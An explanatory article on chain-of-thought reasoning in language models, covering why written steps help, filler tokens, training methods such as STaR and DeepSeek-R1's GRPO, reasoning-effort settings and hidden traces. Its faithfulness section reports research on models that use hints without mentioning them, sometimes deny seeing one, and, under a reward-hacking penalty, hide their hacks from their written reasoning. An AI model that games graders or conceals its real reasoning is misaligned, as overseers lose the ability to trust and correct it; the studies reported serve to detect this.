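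They also trained small transformers from scratch on these tasks. On a version of the cup task, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions, while models that wrote the arrangement after each move did well. A chain of thought gives a model more information during training as well as more computation, so a third group received the same intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not read them back as input. These models did worse than those with a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers, so the benefit apparently came from reading the results back.

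According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) sorts problems by the number of written steps a transformer needs to solve them.

These theorems show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their constructions do not show that training will find such weights. The limits on direct answers concern inputs that grow without bound while the number of layers stays the same. A GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps, and a large model has dozens of layers, so the theorems cannot by themselves explain why 2022 models did so badly on GSM8K without written steps.

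### Which tasks benefited

If written steps mainly add serial computation, they should help most on tasks that require keeping track of intermediate results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models of that time in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. On average, the chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. That small difference may come from the extra computation, since few of the direct answers were given a matching computation budget, such as a vote over several prompts.

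Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, but were close to zero on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Sorting questions by equals signs is a little circular, because a model that works in steps is more likely to write one, but the result suggests that the benefit was largely confined to calculation.

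StrategyQA and MuSR were exceptions. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions break down into several factual steps, and six improved significantly on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Researchers built both datasets to require several steps.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which benefited. A model first turned a word problem into a plan, written as a short Python program. It then either gave the answer directly from the program or worked through the program step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain, and models needed to work through it in steps to do well. The interpreter usually did better still. The written steps therefore served largely to carry out the calculations, slowly and with some errors, as the serial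 explanation predicts.

These results, from a September 2024 paper, concern prompting. They do not establish which tasks benefit when developers train a model to write much longer traces. Sprague and colleagues suggested that models more heavily fine-tuned for chain of thought might extend the benefit to other tasks.

### Exemplars with faulty logic

If the second explanation is right, and the steps steer the model towards a familiar form, exemplars should help even when their logic is wrong. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this with text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 used in the earlier experiments. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in each of eight familiar exemplars so that it no longer supported the answer.

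In one of the problems, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution to the same question subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to also get 39.

Other versions shuffled the order of valid steps or used steps unrelated to the question. Wang, Min and colleagues tested each version on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each require two or more facts. The Bamboogle scores measure how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

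| Exemplars | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in shuffled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant steps | 11.0 | 23.9 |

On GSM8K, the model kept about 73% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting when the exemplars' steps were invalid. When the steps were irrelevant, it did slightly worse than with exemplars that gave only answers. Evidently the steps had to be relevant to the question and in a sensible order, while sound logic mattered much less. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had largely learned to reason in pretraining and that the exemplars mainly showed it what form the output should take. Post-training probably played a part too, because in their preliminary tests the original GPT-3 of the same size gained little from chain-of-thought prompting.

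*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes a similar experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. One of its exemplars states that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018, but still ends with the correct answer. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) treats it as established that invalid exemplars have little effect. That claim is too strong for GSM8K, where invalid exemplars lowered the model's score by nine points.

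These experiments changed the steps in the prompt, but the model still wrote its own steps for the new problem. Wang, Min and colleagues found that when the model answered correctly, its steps were almost always valid, unlike those in the prompt. The results therefore also fit the serial explanation, in which the exemplars prompt the model to write a worked solution and the model can then compute the answer step by step as it writes. Kojima and colleagues' result with "Let's think step by step" also fits, since that sentence contains no logic to copy.

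### Filler in place of steps

A more direct test keeps the extra tokens but removes their content. In the 2022 ablation, LaMDA wrote a row of dots before each answer and did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues think their theory explains this finding. Dots carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer, so they cannot lengthen the sequence of dependent operations.

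Dots can still add parallel computation. The network can work on the problem at each dot, using a separate list of numbers for each position, and attention can carry the results to the position that produces the answer. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that the filler has to come after the problem, because the computation at each token cannot use later tokens.

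Early models did not benefit from this. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study at Redwood Research, found no improvement for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites the same kind of failure but warns against assuming that larger models would fail too. The failure might reflect a basic limit of transformers, or the ability might appear only at larger scale.

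In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had newer models answer mathematics problems without a chain of thought, but added text such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …" between the problem and the answer. With the filler, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on a set of relatively easy competition problems, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It still scored 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the text explaining the filler, which suggests that the explanation was not the main cause of the gain. Many other recent models also improved, though a commenter who tried DeepSeek V3 found no significant gain.

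In the 2022 ablation, LaMDA had to generate a short row of dots, whereas Greenblatt put filler counting up to 300 in the prompt. Despite this difference, Greenblatt's later result makes it hard to treat the ablation as proof that extra tokens are useless without content. Filler also cannot explain most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, since full chains more than doubled LaMDA's score on GSM8K.

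In Greenblatt's baseline, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems with neither written steps nor filler, so it must have done the necessary work within its layers. If the model writes out a solution to one that it solved this way, the text may describe work it could have done without writing anything.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

The third explanation treats the trace as a report, which may be incomplete or false. A trace is called faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers add something to the prompt that is likely to sway the answer, such as a misleading hint. In the cases where it does, they check whether the trace mentions it.

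Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test for language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in their study, text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted what models chose, but the models' chains of thought did not mention it. Anthropic ran a similar study in 2025 on models trained to reason, which also often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes cases in which a model denied seeing any hint although its answer clearly relied on one.

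Researchers find far more mentions of a hint when they read a model's reasoning trace than when they read only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, each of which writes a separate trace before its visible answer. The model mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining cases, about 32%. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

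The gap is wider for some models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. Across all the model families studied, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

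These rates may understate how faithful traces are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check one option first, and the written argument might then determine the answer. Such a trace is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being invented. The rates could also overstate faithfulness, because a model can mention a hint and still misdescribe how it used the hint.

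Training can also change what a trace reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (satisfying an automatic grader without properly doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% over the run, but features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

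In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the difference. Two models could therefore take shortcuts equally often but produce very different traces if only one developer's training put pressure on the text.

A trace shows that the model had an opportunity to carry intermediate results forward in text. Correct answers on a long list of cup moves would be hard to explain unless the model had used that opportunity. On a commonsense question, or a competition problem that the model can solve at once, the trace may have made little difference to the answer. Even when the model relied on its trace, the trace may omit a hint that decided the outcome. A model that writes no trace may still have reasoned, since its layers can carry out several steps internally and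 some newer designs repeat such computation before producing any text.

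## How models were trained to reason without being asked

Without a chain-of-thought prompt, such as worked examples or "Let's think step by step", a model usually went back to answering directly. To make it write steps by default, developers had to change its weights. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues had done, was expensive. A cheaper option was to have the model write its own solutions and use an answer key to choose which ones to train on.

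### STaR: training on the model's own correct solutions

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", started with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. The researchers prompted the model with the examples, and it wrote reasoning steps and an answer for every question. They discarded the outputs with wrong answers, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and had the improved model attempt all the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained weights to avoid overfitting.

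The loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a technique they called rationalization. For each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write steps leading to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on those steps as if it had found them unaided.

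The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, it reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when it was fine-tuned to answer directly. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On addition problems with up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of training. With prompting alone, it had solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums.

STaR checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and a random guess is right a fifth of the time, so some of the reasoning steps the model learned from were probably bad.

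Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their loop approximates a form of reinforcement learning known as policy gradient. If the model answers question x with steps r and answer ŷ, and the correct answer is y, the weights move in the direction

Σₓ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ],

where the gradient ∇ log p is the change in weights that would make this output more likely. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts have no effect. Later methods also learn from wrong attempts, by making them less likely.

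### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek described such a method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It did not fine-tune the base model on solutions beforehand. DeepSeek used a fixed template to instruct the model to reason before answering, with the reasoning inside "think" tags and the answer inside a second pair. DeepSeek therefore asked R1-Zero to reason but gave it no examples of how to do so.

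The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key or, for programming problems, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a grader.

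For each question, the model generated a group of 16 attempts. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts with one another. If they receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose there are four attempts, all in the right format, and only the first has the right answer. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, which leaves rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. Two safeguards limit how far a single update can change the probabilities and how far the model can drift from a reference copy.

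If three of the four attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only 0.58, so a success counts for more on a problem the model rarely solves. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, the same limit Zelikman and colleagues ran into.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. During training, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

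The traces also grew steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Some of the growth depended on the length limit. When DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, both trace length and accuracy jumped.

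### From R1-Zero to R1 and smaller models

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train the released model, R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces. Human annotators and another model rewrote them in a conversational first-person style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten traces. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 further examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. About 200,000 of those examples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and the responses to simple messages such as "hello" contained no chain of thought.

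After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small number of rewritten traces. The next round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8%. Rewarding the model for keeping its trace in one language slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

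DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on traces from the large one, a process called distillation. A distilled model learns to write long traces by imitation and needs no reinforcement learning of its own.

### OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, but gives no algorithm. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, using one attempt per problem:

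| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| MATH (%) | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| MMLU (%) | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (percentile) | 11 | 89 |

(GPT-4o's AIME score is 12% elsewhere in the announcement.) The gain was much smaller on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well and many questions test knowledge. Human raters preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

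OpenAI also reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before each answer. Its charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, so each gain of similar size required multiplying the compute. o1's scores in the table come from the setting with the most thinking time, so o1 differed from GPT-4o in inference compute as well as in training.

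ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1 as applying "let's think step by step" in both training and use. The launch of o1 made "reasoning model" a product category. OpenAI offered it as a separate model alongside GPT-4o, and other companies soon offered their own reasoning models. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits o1 with inspiring DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 model family.

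### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems when its reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model new ways to solve problems or helped it use what it had already learned more reliably.

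Some evidence for the second view came before o1. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave pretrained models questions without a chain-of-thought prompt and changed only the decoding. They started a response from each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and continued each greedily. In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar buys 16. Ordinary greedy decoding gave $60. The response from the tenth-ranked token began "We can calculate", worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $64.

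Wang and Zhou chose among the ten continuations by measuring how far the probability of each answer token exceeded that of the next most likely token. This gap was 0.994 for the $64 answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. The method raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. A vote among ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, so the extra attempts do not explain most of the gain. Useful chains were much rarer on complex artificial tasks, where the model needed worked examples to show it the procedure.

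In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

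On this account, training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given, presumably because it learned methods from a stronger model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, with some manual checks. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model led its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the earlier result, though.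 Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports sharpening on ordinary benchmarks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model failed before training and solved after it. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

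Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models from which their developers had started reinforcement learning. These starting models already wrote long traces, so the comparison covers only what further training added. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from more often solving problems that the starting model could already solve sometimes. Problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had appeared to solve, and confirmed the advance in just 3.5% of them.

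Controlled experiments give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can also create new strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its 256-token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the problems even with 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

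The model did so by combining rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". Training only on successful attempts, as in STaR, brought faster gains at first, but these levelled off because the model also copied invalid shortcuts that appeared in those attempts by chance. GRPO suppressed many of these shortcuts because they were more common in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. In the letter task, however, the token limit made the problems hard, so the base model might have solved more with a longer limit.

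Whether a model learns to combine skills seems to depend on what it has seen before. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers went on to solve problems with more numbers and new solution structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the number of sub-problems a model could chain from two to between three and five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.

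Studies of models' internal activity also conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports no such change in how a 1-billion-parameter model represented arithmetic errors, and describes the field as having "largely settled" on sharpening. That description is premature, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from a month earlier, describes the question as debated. Most of this research covers models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it provides little evidence about the much larger training runs behind leading commercial models.

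Single-attempt accuracy on leaderboards rises whether a model has learned a new method or just uses an old one more reliably. A higher score for a reasoning model therefore does not show that its base model lacked the ability.

### The declining value of asking for steps

Telling a model to reason helps less once it reasons by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much the instruction still helps in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School study. They asked eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times under each condition. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and another told it to think step by step.

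Asking for steps generally raised average accuracy for the five models that the researchers classed as non-reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7%, but GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain was not statistically significant. Asking for steps made little difference to the accuracy of the three reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. It also made their responses take 20% to 80% longer.

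Asking a model to reason step by step could also make its answers less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts, the request lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 13.1%, apparently because it sometimes led to errors on questions the models otherwise got right.

DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts, which include worked examples like those of 2022, consistently made R1 less accurate. It advised users to describe the problem and the required output format without giving examples.

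The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting had begun to decline before reasoning models were common. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) compares chain-of-thought prompts with unmodified ones, and the largest average gain on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. Sprague and colleagues found much larger gains in mathematics that year, but they compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer. The baseline matters because many models write out steps without being asked. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about how to answer, even the models they classed as non-reasoning usually wrote a short chain of thought first.

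## Reasoning as a setting that users and developers control

A model that reasons by default may use extra tokens on questions that don't require reasoning. With the first reasoning models, a customer who wanted a quick answer had to use a different model, such as GPT-4o instead of o1. Model developers soon made the amount of reasoning adjustable within a single model. Most of these controls are settings that a customer's program sends with each prompt through the API (application programming interface).

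### Effort levels and token budgets

In December 2024, OpenAI added a reasoning effort setting to o1's API, with three levels: low, medium and high. OpenAI's current developer guide lists seven values: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Some models accept only a few of them.

Developers train the model to write more before it answers when a request sets a higher effort level. The length also varies with the difficulty of the question, so a level does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, for example, the level is a line of text, such as "Reasoning: high", in the instructions that come before the user's first message.

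A budget, by contrast, is a number of tokens. Anthropic introduced one in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model with a reasoning mode called extended thinking. As Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains, the developer sets a budget on each request, and the tokens the model uses to reason before its final answer count toward it. Google followed in April 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its first hybrid reasoning model according to Android Authority's *Google's new Gemini 2.5 Flash model* (2025). An earlier version of Google's *Gemini thinking* gives the range of Flash's budget as 0 to 24,576 tokens. A budget of 0 turned reasoning off, and a budget of −1 let the model choose how much to reason. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a minimum of 128 tokens, so its reasoning could not be turned off.

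Models do not follow a budget exactly. Google's *Thinking* calls it a soft limit, and a trace may be shorter or longer than requested. The limit was stricter for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When the trace reached its budget, the program running the model inserted a sentence about limited time and closed the reasoning block, so the model had to answer from what it had written so far.

Budgets are measured in tokens from one model to the next, although models split text into tokens differently. Effort levels have no shared unit, and Anthropic's *Effort* warns that the same level produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. Defaults also change, so a request that doesn't set an effort level runs at high on Claude Opus 5 but one level lower, at medium, on Claude Opus 5.5.

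On Claude models, the effort level applies to every token the model generates, including the reasoning trace, explanations and tool calls, which are requests to run a search, a program or another outside tool. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort makes the model read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before it returns to the user. If a model scores higher on a coding benchmark at max effort than at low, the extra reading and checking may account for some of the difference.

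Developers have nevertheless moved from budgets to levels. Google introduced levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes them as relative guidelines rather than token guarantees. According to Google's migration guide, Gemini 4 models return an error if a request contains a numerical budget. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects numerical budgets with an error. Levels are simpler for customers, but an evaluator can no longer ask two of these models for the same amount of reasoning.

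The only strict control left is the limit on total output, which covers both the trace and the answer. The limit does not make the model any briefer, so a long trace can use up all the available tokens before the answer starts. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when developers first try its reasoning models, and warns that they can be charged for a request that produces no visible text.

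OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which is independent of the effort level. Pro mode does more work on each request, and its token count includes all the tokens used to produce the final answer. Two runs at high effort can therefore use different amounts of inference compute if one uses standard mode and the other uses pro.

### How an empty block turns reasoning off

A low effort setting shortens the trace, while an off switch is meant to remove it. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, had an off switch in its chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model continues. In reasoning mode, a response contains a marker that opens the reasoning block, the trace, a marker that closes the block, and then the answer.

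If the developer turns reasoning off, the template starts the model's turn with both markers and nothing between them. The model continues after this empty block. In its training examples, answers followed closed blocks, so the most probable next token is the start of an answer. Both modes use the same weights and differ only in a few tokens at the start of the response.

Users could also switch reasoning off by adding "/no_think" to a message. Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen3 on examples that paired this flag with an empty reasoning block, so the model learned to write the empty block itself. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, uses the flag in a request to calculate 17 × 19 and return only the final integer. It notes that the response may still contain an empty reasoning block. A program that checks only whether the block is present would then wrongly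 record that the model had reasoned.

A model can still write reasoning steps in its answer when its reasoning block is empty. Google warns that with a budget of 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite return no separate reasoning, but their answers may still contain text that reads like reasoning. This setting may therefore hide the separate trace while the model still uses a chain of thought.

Some settings that appear to turn reasoning off only make it unlikely. Google says that the lowest level on Gemini 3 Flash, "minimal", has the same effect as no reasoning for most queries. But Google does not guarantee that reasoning is off, and says the model may still reason a little on complex coding tasks.

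Turning reasoning off can also cause faults that have little to do with the difficulty of the question. Anthropic's *Thinking* reports that Claude Opus 5 without reasoning occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so no tool runs. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer asks for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. These faults may partly explain a lower score with reasoning off.

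### Separate releases and routers

Alibaba abandoned the hybrid design within three months. In July 2025, its Qwen team announced that it would separately train and release "instruct" models, which answer without a separate trace, and "thinking" models, which always write one. The team said that it had decided this after talking to users, and that separate training would give the best quality.

A hybrid model has to produce both long reasoning traces and good direct answers with one set of weights, and training that improves one mode may weaken the other. Releasing separate models avoids this compromise because the developer can choose the training data and rewards for each, but a company that offers both has to host two sets of weights.

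Other developers made the opposite choice. DeepSeek had offered its V3 and R1 models separately, but in August 2025 it released V3.1 as a hybrid with both modes, and V4 is also a hybrid. The difficulty of training two modes together evidently doesn't rule out the design.

OpenAI kept separate models but hid the choice between them. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the "GPT-5" that users selected in ChatGPT was a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router. The router read each message, predicted which model should answer it and sent it there. It based this prediction on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

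OpenAI trained the router on evidence such as when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. The router only had to predict whether a longer attempt would be worthwhile, not solve the problem itself.

A hybrid model uses the same weights in every mode, whereas a router may send a prompt to a different model. Two people who selected GPT-5 in ChatGPT could therefore get answers from different models, and one of them could switch models by rewording a question. A test run through ChatGPT measured the router's choices as well as the models' abilities. Developers using the API could avoid this by requesting a particular model.

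### Models that set their own amount of reasoning

By 2026, leading models were choosing whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic calls its version adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model evaluates each request to make this choice. Developers can set an effort level, which changes how likely the model is to reason and how deeply. Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the request by default.

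The default for Claude models changed at about the same time. Of the 19 models in Anthropic's documentation, the seven numbered 4.5 to 4.8 answer without reasoning by default. The other 12, Claude Mythos Preview and the models numbered 5 and above, default to adaptive thinking. An evaluator who ran the same code on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 with the default settings would have tested only Opus 5 with reasoning.

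Nine of the 19 models return an error if the developer tries to disable reasoning. One of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has a "between_tools" option that turns off reasoning before the answer but keeps short progress updates between tool calls. With Claude Opus 5, developers can turn off reasoning at high effort or below, but not at xhigh or max.

Even a model whose reasoning cannot be turned off may not write a trace every time. With adaptive thinking, a Claude model may skip reasoning on a simple request, so a single run of a benchmark with both easy and hard questions could include answers with and without a trace. A lower effort setting would presumably increase the share without one.

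Prompts have also become less effective at controlling reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Meincke and colleagues used a similar instruction in 2025 to get direct answers from models, but on Fable 5.2 such a prompt could produce a "direct answer" that followed a long reasoning trace.

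Some models can now reason partway through a response as well as at the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and can reason again after each tool call. OpenAI also lets developers change the effort level during a conversation on supported models, for example from low to high before a difficult request. The API's responses still report the original level, so a log that records only this field would show the wrong setting after a change.

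### Hidden traces

A model can write a reasoning trace that no one outside the developer can read. The model still does the computation behind a hidden trace and can use every token of it when writing the answer.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone who ran the model could read its full traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full trace. The Claude 4 models return summaries instead, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records. At first, Anthropic said only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising. Now every trace it shows is a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and no setting returns the original.

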